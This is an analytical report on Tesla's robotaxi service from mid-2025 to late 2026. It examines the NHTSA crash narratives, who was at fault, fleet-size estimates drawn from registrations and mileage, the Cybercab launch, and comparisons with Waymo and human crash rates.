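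Electrek thought these problems were really safety constraints. They are hard to separate from safety, because Tesla could make the cars less hesitant by letting them accept more risk, and a line of stopped robotaxis can hold up an ambulance. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving at the University of South Carolina, saw the problems as likely signs that the technology was not ready. Garrett Nelson, the CFRA analyst who had doubted Tesla's pace at the launch, called the fleet "well short of even our very bearish outlook", but he also thought the caution made sense given the cost of a serious accident.

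Musk has also blamed state and federal regulators for the slow rollout. That explanation doesn't fit Texas, where Tesla needed no authorization for its first eleven months. Tesla also obtained test permits in Arizona and Nevada in 2025 but had not launched in either state by June 2026.

Musk told investors that Robotaxi's expansion had led to no accidents or injuries, and Elluswamy claimed "zero incidents", citing Tesla's filings with NHTSA. By then, Tesla had reported 15 crashes in Austin to the agency, including one that sent someone to the hospital. Musk and Elluswamy could have been right if they meant only the cars without a monitor, but Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold the crash descriptions needed to check this.

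## May 2026: what the crash descriptions showed once they were public

In mid-May 2026, about three weeks after that call, NHTSA's monthly data release included the full narratives of all 17 crashes that Tesla had reported for its Austin robotaxis from July 2025 to March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. All 17 cars had a safety monitor on board, including those in the December and January crashes, for which Claims Journal could not confirm this in February. The reports published by then support what Musk and Elluswamy said, if they meant only the unsupervised cars.

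### Why Tesla opened its reports

Until then, Tesla had withheld every crash narrative as confidential business information, unlike Waymo, Zoox and its other rivals. Tesla itself made the narratives public by sending NHTSA new versions of its old reports without the request for confidentiality. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one with a filing date of March 20, 2026. NHTSA's releases usually cover reports filed up to the middle of a month and come out about a month later, so a report filed on March 20 would miss the March cutoff and wait for the April one. That probably explains why the narratives weren't public until May.

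Tesla's reason for the disclosure is not publicly known, but no court ordered it. The Washington Post had sued NHTSA for crash records from cars with driver-assistance systems. On March 25, five days after Tesla's filing, a federal judge ruled that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's narratives in those records, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The judge accepted that publishing them would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

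Tesla had not given up on confidentiality in general. On March 9, it asked NHTSA to keep a submission about eight other reported incidents confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). Platform Aeronaut still shows the narrative of an April 2025 driver-assistance crash in Las Vegas as redacted.

The most likely reason Tesla disclosed the narratives is that secrecy had started to hurt it more than it helped. In February, articles had claimed that its robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers, and the narratives made many of the crashes look less bad. Tesla also seems to have made the narratives of its two March crashes public from the start, since they lack the opening sentence that marks the others as updates.

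The narratives give little reason to have kept them secret. Tesla had argued that competitors could use its crash data to judge its progress, according to Electrek. But most of the narratives are only a few sentences long, and they describe what the car did, such as hitting a metal chain, without explaining how the software works. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA on May 4 that some technical details may deserve protection, but objected to letting companies withhold narratives that help researchers understand how a crash happened. NHTSA kept the rule, so Tesla can still ask it to withhold future narratives.

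### What happened in the 17 crashes

The table sorts the crashes by what the narratives describe. The pedicab, a bicycle taxi that NHTSA's data list as a cyclist, is in the first row because it hit a stationary robotaxi.

| What happened | Crashes | Robotaxi's speed | Injuries reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the robotaxi while it stood still | 6 | 0 mph | None |
| Another vehicle hit the robotaxi while it moved slowly | 2 | 2 and 6 mph | One minor, with hospital treatment |
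| The software drove forward into a stationary object | 4 | 4, 6, 17 and 18 mph | None |
| The software reversed into a stationary object | 2 | 1 and 2 mph | None |
| The robotaxi and a dog collided | 1 | 27 mph | None |
| A remote operator drove the robotaxi into an object | 2 | 8 and 9 mph | One minor, without hospital treatment |

Three of the stationary robotaxis were hit from behind while waiting, one at a red light, one at a flashing yellow arrow and one at a stop sign. The pedicab clipped a robotaxi's mirror as it passed, a motor scooter touched the rear of another robotaxi while squeezing through a gap, and a turning city bus scraped another with its bicycle rack. In the crash at 6 mph, a car was reversing the wrong way out of a parking aisle. The robotaxi slowed and steered away, but the other car kept reversing.

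While the software was driving, robotaxis moving forward hit a chain at the entrance to a parking lot, a trailer hitch sticking out into a residential street, the bed of a parked tow truck, and a curb. In reverse, they hit a wooden electrical pole and another curb. Electrek thought these crashes pointed to trouble with small or unusual obstacles and suspected that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped. That is plausible for the chain and the hitch, which are thin and easy to overlook, but the robotaxi that hit the tow truck was passing between it and a parked car and may simply have misjudged the gap.

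The narratives also show that some of the data fields, which were all that outsiders had in February, are wrong. Platform Aeronaut lists the robotaxi that hit the dog as "stopped", but in the narrative it was driving toward a green light. When Tesla refiled its reports on the chain and on one of the remote-operator crashes, it mistakenly entered an air bag deployment and a tow, then corrected both.

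Two other reports still list the robotaxi as towed, one for the crash with the reversing car and one for the crash in which the trailer hitch touched only a side mirror. Neither narrative mentions a tow, so these are probably mistakes of the same kind. Tesla's national benchmark treats a crash as major when a car has to be towed, so a researcher who relied on the tow field alone might wrongly count both as major.

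### Three cases that are hard to judge

The most serious injury came in July 2025. A robotaxi stopped in a right-turn lane with a yield sign, then crept forward at up to 2 mph while still waiting to merge, and an SUV hit it from behind. The safety monitor later reported pain and sought medical evaluation. Tesla amended its report of this crash in December to add the hospital visit.

The narrative makes an innocent delay more plausible, because the monitor may not have felt hurt at the scene. But the monitor was a Tesla employee, so the company should have found out about the injury fairly quickly. NHTSA requires an update within a month after a company learns something new about the severity of a crash. Tesla therefore met the deadline only if it first heard about the medical visit in November or December, and the narrative does not give a date.

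Electrek blamed the SUV's driver, as most people would, but asked whether the robotaxi's caution had contributed to the crash. Drivers in a merging lane often look over their shoulder for a gap and assume the car in front has gone. A car that starts and then hesitates is easy to hit, whether a person or software is driving it.

The crash with the dog was the fastest of the 17. The dog ran into the intersection from the right, and the robotaxi braked and moved left. The dog kept running toward the car, struck the bottom of the front bumper and ended up in the path of a van. The dog was last seen running away from the street and then back toward it. A careful human driver might well have hit the dog too, and might not have reported it.

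In December, a robotaxi carrying a passenger punctured a rear tire on uneven pavement. It slowed down and pulled over, and the flat tire touched the corner of a curb. The software then began a "minimal risk condition" maneuver, the industry's term for bringing a car to a safe stop when it can't continue. Pulling over was the right response to a puncture, but it's unclear from the narrative whether an attentive driver would have avoided the uneven pavement.

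### Remote operators at the controls

The two crashes under remote control began in much the same way. In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and failed to continue, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, turned left across the street, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla reported one minor injury, presumably to the monitor, who was the only person in the car.

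In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took control while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping a fender and a tire.

Before May, the public could not have known that a person was steering during the January crash. Audacy described it as a collision with a fixed object during a lane departure in a construction zone, which sounds like a software error. In Platform Aeronaut's copy of the data, the structured fields list the automated system as "Verified Engaged" and the operator type as "None". "Verified Engaged" is defensible because the reporting order covers any crash within 30 seconds of the system being in use, but "None" is misleading because an operator was driving the car. Electrek (2026) reported in July that Tesla first entered a remote operator in the operator type field for a later crash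 in Houston.

Both operators stayed below the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey in March. The limit kept the impacts slow, but the cars still hit large stationary objects, and one impact hurt someone. Tesla has not explained what went wrong. A poor camera view, a delay in the data link, or human error could have contributed.

Two crashes are too few to show how risky remote driving is, especially because Tesla won't disclose how often its operators take over. Those two are 12% of the 17 crashes, though, and operators almost certainly drive only a tiny share of the miles. If that share were 1%, which is probably too high, remote driving would have had about 13 times as many crashes per mile as the software. Some of that difference would be expected, since operators take over in awkward places where the software has already got stuck. Crashes per takeover would be a fairer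 measure, but only Tesla can calculate it.

In both crashes, a monitor was sitting in the car and did not stop it in time. An unsupervised car has no monitor, so a remote operator's mistake is more likely to go uncorrected. Remote driving can free a stuck robotaxi, but it is a weak safeguard against crashes. It also introduces a way of crashing that Waymo avoids by having its remote staff give advice instead of steering.

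### Who decided that six were Tesla's fault

*Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, on the blog of the Tesla accessories shop Basenor, counts "only 6" minor contacts in which Tesla's system "was deemed at fault or partially at fault". The article shows a post by an X account called TeslaNewswire. The wording leaves out who assigned fault. It wasn't NHTSA, which publishes what companies submit without ruling on blame. Platform Aeronaut prints a reminder of this under each report.

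The narratives describe six crashes in which the software drove or reversed into something stationary, which matches Basenor's count. Basenor may have used that rule, which is reasonable, but other reasonable rules give different numbers. Excluding the punctured-tire crash lowers the count to five. Including the two crashes with remote operators driving raises it to eight, and those crashes belong in any judgment of the service as a whole because Tesla employs the operators and chose to let them drive.

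*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) sorts the crashes by who or what made contact. It labels eight "third-party", seven "ADS contact" and two "teleop", for remote operation. The seven "ADS contact" crashes weren't all the software's fault, since they include the dog that ran into the car. Electrek concluded that most of the crashes "were not the fault of the autonomous system", which is correct if the remote operators' crashes don't count against the software. Including its remote operators, Tesla was to blame for eight of the 17 crashes and not for the other nine.

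All of these judgments rest on Tesla's own account. Tesla might have described a sudden stop as "yielding", for example, and readers couldn't tell without the company's video of the crash, which isn't public. But most of the descriptions are too specific to allow much spin, and Tesla did disclose two crashes that make its operators look bad.

### Counting fault on both sides

Comparing the six at-fault crashes with the usual figure for human drivers would make Tesla's robotaxis look safer than they are, because the human figure includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Suppose a fleet drives exactly as well as people do and has ten crashes, five of them its own fault. Human drivers would also have ten crashes over the same distance, so comparing the fleet's five with the humans' ten would make the fleet look twice as safe as it is.

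A fair comparison would apply one rule for fault to both groups, on the same streets and with the same minimum damage. Whoever applies it should be independent of Tesla and see video or other evidence from both sides. Insurance claims come closest, since insurers routinely decide who has to pay, but few people file a claim over a scuffed mirror. The total number of crashes is also useful, because even a perfect count of at-fault crashes would miss those that a car can cause by braking or hesitating unexpectedly without being legally to blame.

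The human figure also includes blameless drivers, so the fact that other people caused many of Tesla's crashes does not by itself refute the February rate. The narratives do allow a rough comparison of at-fault crashes. Tesla was responsible for seven of the 14 crashes behind the February rate, six caused by the software and one in which the remote operator hit the fence. If the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and is one driver's fault, human drivers are at fault in about 56% of the crashes they are in. Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles then implies 1.94 at-fault crashes for an average driver over the 800,000 miles that Electrek assumed. The table compares that number with three counts of Tesla's at-fault crashes.

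| At-fault robotaxi crashes counted | Number | Ratio to human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 3.6 | 1.4 to 7.4 |
| Only those at 6 mph or more | 4 | 2.1 | 0.6 to 5.3 |
| The same, without the mirror contact and the punctured tire | 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 3.7 |

Counting only at-fault crashes on both sides lowers the robotaxis' crash rate from 4.0 to 3.6 times the human rate. Comparing the six at-fault robotaxi crashes with all human crashes, which favors Tesla, would still leave the robotaxis at 1.7 times the human rate. If Electrek's mileage is about right, crashes caused by other drivers therefore don't fully explain the gap.

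Their better argument is that the contacts were slight, since Tesla's human benchmark may leave out the slightest ones. Without those, only the crashes involving the chain and the fence remain, and the robotaxis' crash rate is about the same as human drivers'. But with only two crashes, the true ratio of the robotaxis' rate to the human rate could be almost anything from a small fraction to nearly four.

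The narratives also lower the number of crashes that a monitor might have prevented. In eight of the 17, someone else hit the robotaxi, and a monitor could have done little about the dog or the puncture. Pressing the stop button earlier might have helped in the remaining seven, which include the two under remote control. Most of the other ten would probably have happened in an unsupervised car as well.

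## July to December 2026: rapid registration and a report of eight active cars

During the summer of 2026, Tesla stopped using monitors on most of its rides outside California. It offered its first unsupervised rides outside Texas in Miami on July 3, then added Orlando and Tampa on July 21, the day before it reported its second-quarter results.

In Florida, Tesla's map covered 59 square miles in Miami, 26 in Orlando and 24 in Tampa, together less than half of its territory in Austin. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* noted that Tesla often served only the outlying parts of its new cities. A year earlier, Musk had promised growth at a "hyper-exponential rate", but he was more guarded in July when analysts asked about the slow rollout. Elluswamy was more confident. According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*,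 he told investors that the time to open a new city would "trend towards zero" and that Tesla would eventually open whole states at once.

Tesla reported that paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles since the 2025 launch and that its cars had driven 380,000 miles without an employee monitoring on board. An employee was therefore on board for about 85% of the paid miles, or more if some of the 380,000 miles were unpaid.

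The monitors in Austin seem to have been gone by late August, as Bonk and The Next Web reported, although tracking data can't rule out an occasional ride with one. In early September, James (2026) wrote in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* only that "most" operations outside the Bay Area ran without a monitor.

On August 31, Tesla expanded its Austin territory by about 9%, to 288 square miles. Teslarati reported that this was the first expansion in ten months, so the territory must have covered about 264 square miles in June, when Electrek calculated that the unsupervised cars might have to cover thousands of square miles.

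### The Cybercab

Tesla introduced the Cybercab in Austin on September 3, at an invitation-only event for supporters and influencers. Executives spoke for about 15 minutes, and Musk did not attend. Elluswamy told guests they could go outside and take a ride, and that the service was "open to the entire public", according to Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin* (2026). The rides were available only in parts of the city, according to CBT News. Paid rides began the next day, and Tesla plans to raise fares when demand is high.

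The Cybercab is a gold two-seater that Tesla designed never to have a driver. It has no steering wheel, pedals, side mirrors or rear window, and its doors open and close by themselves. Passengers have a 22-inch touchscreen for films, music and games. *方向盘踏板全不要！特斯拉无人出租开始接单，上车只管睡觉* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reported that the car has eight cameras and the same type of computer as a current Model 3 or Model Y. Tesla therefore kept the Model Y's approach to sensing. The car weighs about 3,100 pounds and can travel about 290 miles on a full battery. Tesla says it chose two seats because more than 90% of vehicle miles involve no more than two people. Larger groups can still order a Model Y.

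The Cybercab's lack of driving controls limits what people can do when something goes wrong. Tesla can put an employee back behind the wheel of a Model Y whenever it loses confidence in the software, but nobody on board a Cybercab can steer, and a safety monitor would take up one of its two seats. The Austin Fire Department pointed out that firefighters can't get in and drive a stalled Cybercab out of a blocked street, so they have had to learn to move it with the touchscreen. On launch day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified a car without driving controls as meeting federal safety standards.

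When Musk unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, he promised a price below $30,000, an operating cost of 20 cents a mile and wireless charging only. 爱范儿 judged that Tesla had kept only a small part of these promises. Production did start in April 2026, in the year Musk had named. But by the launch Tesla had not announced a price or an operating cost, and the production car has an ordinary charging port.

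The first reviewers liked the ride more than the service. Mack DeGeurin, who spent an hour in a Cybercab for The Verge in September, found it "welcomely smooth" but complained of slow pickups, poorly chosen drop-off points and timid driving. In early October, CNBC described a "rocky first month" in which passengers complained about waiting times, wrong drop-off locations and door problems. Electrek reported on a 10-minute trip that turned into a 70-minute detour.

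Riders had made the same complaints about the Model Ys in the spring, except for those about the doors. The software and the number of cars Tesla had on the road probably caused them, and a new vehicle body would not fix either. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026) had warned customers to expect a wait, since Tesla had registered only 45 Cybercabs in a Texas fleet of 420.

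### Eight active cars

On September 22, less than three weeks after the launch, Electrek published an article similar to Jalopnik's from March. In *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, Lambert (2026) used Robotaxi Tracker's data to report that only eight Tesla robotaxis had been active in Austin in the previous seven days. The count had passed 100 in early September, after staying between 20 and 40 for most of the year. Lambert called the surge a "pump" for the launch. He noted that Tesla had started the service with about the same number of cars in June 2025, and concluded that fifteen months of promises had brought "no net growth".

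The same article gives three larger figures.

| Tesla robotaxis, September 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| On the Texas register | 476 |
| Of those, matched to a license plate seen on the road | 265 |
| Of those, seen in the last 30 days | 179 |
| Seen carrying passengers in the last 7 days | 8 |

Lambert used the table's top rows to argue that a registration is only a database entry, "not a car giving rides". That is correct, and Tesla's supporters had been citing the registered total as if it were a working fleet. But some of the gap is due to timing, because Tesla had added 285 of the 476 cars in the previous 30 days and observers had had little time to find them.

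The shorter window explains only part of the drop from 179 cars to eight. Even if no car was reported twice, a week should produce 7/30 of the month's count, or about 42 cars, and in May the weekly count was about 60% of the monthly count. The 179 cars may have been spread across Texas while the eight were in Austin, but Austin alone had more than 100 in early September, so a week there should still produce at least 23.

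So either far fewer cars were carrying passengers by the third week of September, or far fewer people were reporting them. Lambert wrote that far fewer ride videos appeared once the influencers had left the city, which supports the second explanation. Enthusiasts taking ride after ride would have sent Robotaxi Tracker an unusual number of reports. The count of eight is also stricter by Lambert's description, since it covers cars seen with passengers, while the 179 includes cars that someone merely saw.

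The count above 100 is the more reliable of the two Austin figures because it is based on cars that people saw, while the other may omit cars that were out but went unseen. Tesla had registered only 45 Cybercabs by the launch, so more than half of the cars seen in service that week were probably Model Ys.

The launch may still have raised the real number for a few days. Tesla had about 314 cars on the Texas register on September 1, according to 车圈内参's *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026), a post from a Chinese car channel. By the event it had 420, and all the added cars were Model Ys. That fits Lambert's suspicion that Tesla was preparing its numbers for the event, though any company expecting a busy week would want more cars ready.

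### Testing the count against the mileage

Tesla's mileage figures provide a check on the sightings because they don't depend on people spotting the cars. Tesla has given four mileage totals for driving without a monitor, all counted from January 22, 2026.

Elluswamy gave the figure of 380,000 miles on July 22. Fox Business confirms that it covers six cities (Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa). Orlando and Tampa had opened only the day before and Miami less than three weeks earlier, so most of the miles must have come from Texas. James reported that Tesla announced a total of more than one million miles at the Cybercab event on September 3, without a breakdown by city. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese account of Tesla's third-quarter results, gives a total of nearly 3.2 million kilometers by the end of September, or about 2 million miles. By October 21, the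 total had passed 3.3 million.

Tesla has not said how many of these miles were driven with a passenger on board. The totals may include trips to pick someone up, and they don't measure how many rides the cars gave.

The number of cars equals the total miles driven per day divided by the miles an average car covers in a day. That average isn't public. A car that averages 15 mph including stops covers 200 miles in about 13 hours, which would be a full day of driving. A car that spends half its time waiting for a passenger might cover 100 miles. The table shows the number of cars under three assumptions about daily mileage per car.

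| Period in 2026 | Miles added | Miles per day | Cars at 100 miles a day | Cars at 200 | Cars at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 to July 22 | 380,000 | 2,100 | 21 | 10 | 7 |
| July 22 to September 3 | 620,000 | 14,400 | 144 | 72 | 48 |
| September 3 to 30 | 1 million | 37,000 | 370 | 185 | 123 |
| October 1 to 21 | 1.3 million | 62,000 | 620 | 310 | 207 |

From September 3 to October 21, the cars averaged about 48,000 miles a day, equivalent to 240 cars driving 200 miles each. These averages cover all cities together. They are approximate because Tesla announced the totals as milestones and may have passed one million some days before the event.

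#### What the mileage implies for the spring

Mileage rose steeply between January and July, which the average for the period does not show. 苏 wrote that total mileage grew eightfold during the third quarter, which puts it at about 250,000 miles at the end of June. To reach 380,000 by July 22, it must have grown by about 14% a week. This is consistent with Elluswamy's statement on the July call that mileage had been growing at a double-digit weekly rate for months.

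If the same growth rate held all spring, the unsupervised cars were driving only about 600 miles a day in mid-March. Three cars could cover that distance at 200 miles a day each, or six at 100, so Tesla's own figures support Jalopnik's impression of a tiny fleet. They don't show whether Tesla had withdrawn four of its eight cars or was using all eight in turn.

The calculation also gives a rough idea of how far each car drove. Insurance Journal reported that Tesla had 59 cars on the Texas register in early June. At the same growth rate, the unsupervised fleet was then driving about 3,200 miles a day, or 54 miles for each registered car. Either the cars drove much less than 200 miles a day or many of them stayed parked.

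#### What the mileage implies for September

In September, the cars drove about 37,000 miles a day. If each car drove 200 miles a day, that would take 185 cars across the six cities, close to the 179 that observers had seen in Texas within 30 days. If each drove 100 miles, it would take 370, and observers would have missed many of them. Even at 300 miles a day, more than a Cybercab can drive on one charge, it would take over 120 cars.

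Lambert's figure was only for Austin, so testing it requires Austin's share of the miles. According to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report shows that the Dallas cars drove 608,130 miles without a monitor from January 22 to October 18, second only to Austin. Austin's cars must therefore have driven more than 608,130 of the roughly 3.3 million miles, or at least 18%.

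If that share held in September, Austin's cars drove at least 6,800 miles a day. Eight cars would each have had to drive 850 miles a day to cover that distance, averaging 35 mph around the clock without stopping to charge or to let anyone in. Tesla did not yet run the service all night. If each car drove 200 miles a day, Austin needed at least 34 cars, and at 100 miles each it needed at least 68. The true numbers were probably higher, because 18% is the lowest share that the Dallas figure allows.

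One weakness of the test is that it uses an average for the month, while Lambert's count covered one week. If Tesla had almost closed the Austin service that week, the total might have fallen by as little as 50,000 miles, too few to detect in a figure rounded to 2 million. But the complaints CNBC collected about September concern slow pickups, bad drop-offs and doors, which are complaints about a service that was running. It is much more likely that the people who report cars lost interest than that only eight cars were at work that week.

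The Austin service drove 7,000 miles in its first month, or about 230 a day, with a monitor in every car. By September 2026, it was driving at least 30 times as far each day, apparently without monitors. The claim of "no net growth" since June 2025 is therefore wrong under any interpretation of the mileage figures.

### From 476 registered cars to 1,958

Lambert had better support for his warning against relying on the Texas register. It grew much faster in the autumn than anyone could check, and it still didn't show which cars were carrying passengers.

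| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | Model Ys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | 0 | 59 | 59 |
| September 1 | 45 | 269 | 314 |
| September 3 | 45 | 375 | 420 |
| September 22 | 67 | 409 | 476 |
| October 21 | 449 | 362 | 811 |
| November 17 | 773 | 734 | 1,507 |
| December 4 | 1,224 | 734 | 1,958 |

The Texas register passed 1,000 cars between October 21 and November 10, 2026, about 16 months after the launch. Musk's original target was 1,000 in Austin alone, which he had predicted Tesla would reach in a "few months."

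The number of Model Ys fell by 47 between September 22 and October 21, so Tesla also removes cars from the list. The number of Model Ys then doubled by mid-November. Tesla opened Fort Worth on November 2 and San Antonio on November 9, both with Model Ys, which may explain much of that increase. After November 17, all the growth came from Cybercabs.

Tesla registers the cars in large batches. The register listed 573 Cybercabs from the end of October until the afternoon of November 17, when Tesla added 200 at once. It added another 285 on Thanksgiving Day, November 26, which brought the total to 1,107, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026). Tesla is unlikely to have put 285 cars into service on a public holiday. The registration dates show when Tesla did the paperwork, and the cars may enter service weeks later. A video from mid-November showed more than 50 Cybercabs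 in a Dallas parking lot, with a transporter bringing more, several days before Tesla offered Cybercab rides in the city.

*Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported on November 29 that riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs, or 47%. The share rises to 63% without the 285 that Tesla had registered three days earlier. The 518 is probably a cumulative count, so some of those cars may have stopped running since. It is still a large change from September 22, when observers had matched 265 Tesla robotaxis of both models to license plates and Tesla had registered just 67 Cybercabs.

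October's mileage also suggests that many of the registered cars were idle. The cars drove about 62,000 miles a day that month, which is what 310 cars would cover at 200 miles each, and some of those were in Florida. Tesla had 811 cars on the Texas register by October 21. If all of them had been working, they would have averaged less than 80 miles a day. Treating the register as the working fleet might have overstated it by a factor of two or three, but that would have been a smaller error than treating Lambert's eight cars as the whole Austin fleet in September.

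#### November: more cities and longer hours

After adding Fort Worth and San Antonio, Tesla offered unsupervised rides in eight cities, five in Texas and three in Florida. By November 12, it was running the service around the clock in all of them. Longer hours let each car give more rides, so it will be harder to estimate the number of cars from mileage after mid-November using the same assumptions.

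Cybercab rides started in Dallas on November 19, as Elluswamy had told investors in October they would. Until then, the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin, although Tesla had registered more than 770 of them.

Manufacturing capacity doesn't limit the size of Tesla's fleet. Axios reported that Tesla can make 125,000 Cybercabs a year, or about 340 a day. At that rate, it could build every Cybercab on the December 4 register in less than four days. Tesla is still adding capacity. It plans to stop making its Cybertruck pickup in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for the Cybercab, and to spend €3 billion on its Berlin site, where a new plant could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. On launch day, it also put up a web form for people who want to buy a fleet of Cybercabs or build places to service them. These plans only make sense if the number of cars Tesla trusts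 to drive alone keeps growing very quickly.

### How Tesla compares with Waymo

In late May, Waymo led Tesla on the Texas register by 577 cars to 42. Tesla passed Waymo on November 10, with 1,302 cars to 1,297. Waymo briefly regained the lead, but Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs on November 17 and moved ahead by 1,507 to 1,321. Waymo's total consisted of 874 Jaguar I-PACEs and 447 of its newer Ojai model.

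This lead is weak evidence of which company carries more people in Texas, because neither publishes its rides there and either may have cars parked. Nationally, Waymo is far larger. The Texas Tribune, citing Robotaxi Tracker, reported at the time of the Cybercab launch that Tesla had more than 200 unsupervised cars in six cities, while Waymo had more than 4,000 driverless cars in 14. The mileage for September is consistent with this, and suggests that Tesla was using between about 120 and 370 cars.

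The gap in driverless miles is even wider. James put Waymo's total at more than 200 million when Tesla announced its first million. That was already low, since an analysis Waymo released later in the autumn covered more than 270 million miles through June. Tesla had reached 3.3 million by October 21, little more than 1% of that.

Waymo also reported in October that it completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Tesla doesn't publish a weekly figure, but its mileage gives a rough upper limit. At October's pace, its unsupervised cars drove about 430,000 miles a week. If every mile had carried a passenger and the average ride had been five miles long, they would have given about 87,000 rides a week, roughly a sixth of Waymo's number. The real figure must be lower, because the cars also drive empty between rides.

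Tesla was catching up quickly, though. Its cumulative unsupervised mileage grew by about 18% a week between July 22 and October 21. If its rides grew at the same rate from that ceiling, they would match Waymo's current number in about eleven weeks. But a fleet of a few hundred cars can double much more easily than one of several thousand, and each new city Tesla enters needs charging, cleaning and remote staff.

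## July to December 2026: the crash record without monitors, and the regulators

On the July 22 earnings call, Elluswamy also told investors that the unsupervised cars had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". He said any incidents Tesla had reported involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", according to Fox Business.

Elluswamy did not say what would make an incident notable, and unsupervised cars had crashed several times by then. In November, Brad Munchen's newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted three such crashes a month from May through July in NHTSA's crash reports. Six to nine of them therefore happened before the call ended.

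Some of these crashes may fit Elluswamy's description. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi NHTSA Data* repeats a post about two crashes between mid-June and mid-July, both blamed on the other driver. Basenor attributes that judgment to NHTSA, but the agency doesn't judge fault. A Houston crash that Electrek reported in July doesn't fit, because a remote operator was driving the robotaxi. Tesla seems to have run its few Houston cars without monitors from the start, so this crash probably belonged in Elluswamy's account.

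The distance was also too short to show much. At the human crash rates Tesla used in October, average drivers would be expected to have about one injury crash in 380,000 miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

### The first Robotaxi Safety Report

Tesla had a stronger case three months later, when it published its first safety report on the robotaxis. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a brief on a Chinese news site, reports that the cars had driven 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) by October 18. Nobody had been hurt, no air bag had opened, and no robotaxi had hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla calculated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four crashes in which an air bag opened over the same distance.

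These miles were almost certainly all driven without a monitor. IT之家's account of the same report describes the Dallas miles as unmonitored and gives January 22 as the starting date. The total also matches Tesla's unsupervised mileage, which passed 3.3 million by October 21 and was growing by about 62,000 miles a day, so it was about 3.1 million three days earlier. Adding the rides with an employee on board since the 2025 launch would bring the figure above 5 million.

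DoNews places the miles in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California, although Tesla's California service still had drivers. The brief carries a notice that an AI model generated it, so the list of places may be a mistake.

The count starts on January 22, so it leaves out the two injuries from 2025, both of which happened in cars with a monitor. That start date is reasonable for a report on driverless operation, but "no injuries" isn't true of the robotaxi service as a whole.

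### How much zero crashes can show

Crashes can be treated like the sightings of robotaxis in March, so the chance of none is e^(−*n*), where *n* is the number expected. With nine injury crashes expected, that chance is e^(−9), or about 0.01%. With four air bag crashes expected, it is e^(−4), or about 2%. If Tesla's figures are right, luck is a poor explanation for the absence of either kind of crash.

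The same method gives a 95% interval of zero to 3.7 crashes for a fleet's long-run average over a distance in which it had no crashes of a given kind. The robotaxis' true injury crash rate could therefore be as high as 41% of the human rate, and their true air bag crash rate as high as 92%.

3.1 million miles is too short a distance to judge the rate of rarer and worse crashes. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers implies that people driving in its cities have about one serious-injury crash every 4.7 million miles. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

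| Over 3.1 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes (Tesla's figure) | 9 | 0.01% |
| Air bag crashes (Tesla's figure) | 4 | 2% |
| Serious-injury crashes (from Waymo's comparison) | 0.7 | 52% |
| Deaths (national rate) | 0.04 | 96% |

Even a fleet that killed people ten times as often as human drivers do would have had about a two-in-three chance of driving 3.1 million miles without a death. None of Tesla's three measures covers minor crashes, such as a car backing into a pole.

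#### Are nine and four the right numbers?

DoNews gives police data as the source of the human figures but doesn't explain how Tesla adjusted them. Tesla uses a different baseline for customers' cars, a tow-based national average.

The air bag figure looks modest. Waymo's comparison implies that human drivers in its cities have about 1.6 such crashes per million miles, or five over Tesla's distance, while Tesla expected only four.

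Tesla's estimate that an average driver would have nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles looks high by national standards. American police record roughly six million crashes a year, and about 28% of them hurt or kill someone. With 1.8 vehicles in the average crash, and an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report, an average driver would have about four injury crashes over that distance. City streets are more dangerous per mile than American roads overall, which may explain Tesla's higher figure. Even if only four were expected, the chance of having none would be under 2%.

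Tesla also had some control over the conditions its robotaxis drove in. It chose the areas, it didn't run the service overnight during this period, and Electrek reported in February that the Austin service shut down in the rain. Unless Tesla adjusted for this, its human figures include overnight drunk driving and driving in storms. A fair benchmark would have a lower crash rate, though nobody outside Tesla can say how much lower.

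#### An injury that Tesla's total leaves out

According to Motorhead, Tesla's claim of no injuries conflicts with its own crash reports. Motorhead found that someone needed hospital treatment after a crash in August or September involving one unsupervised robotaxi.

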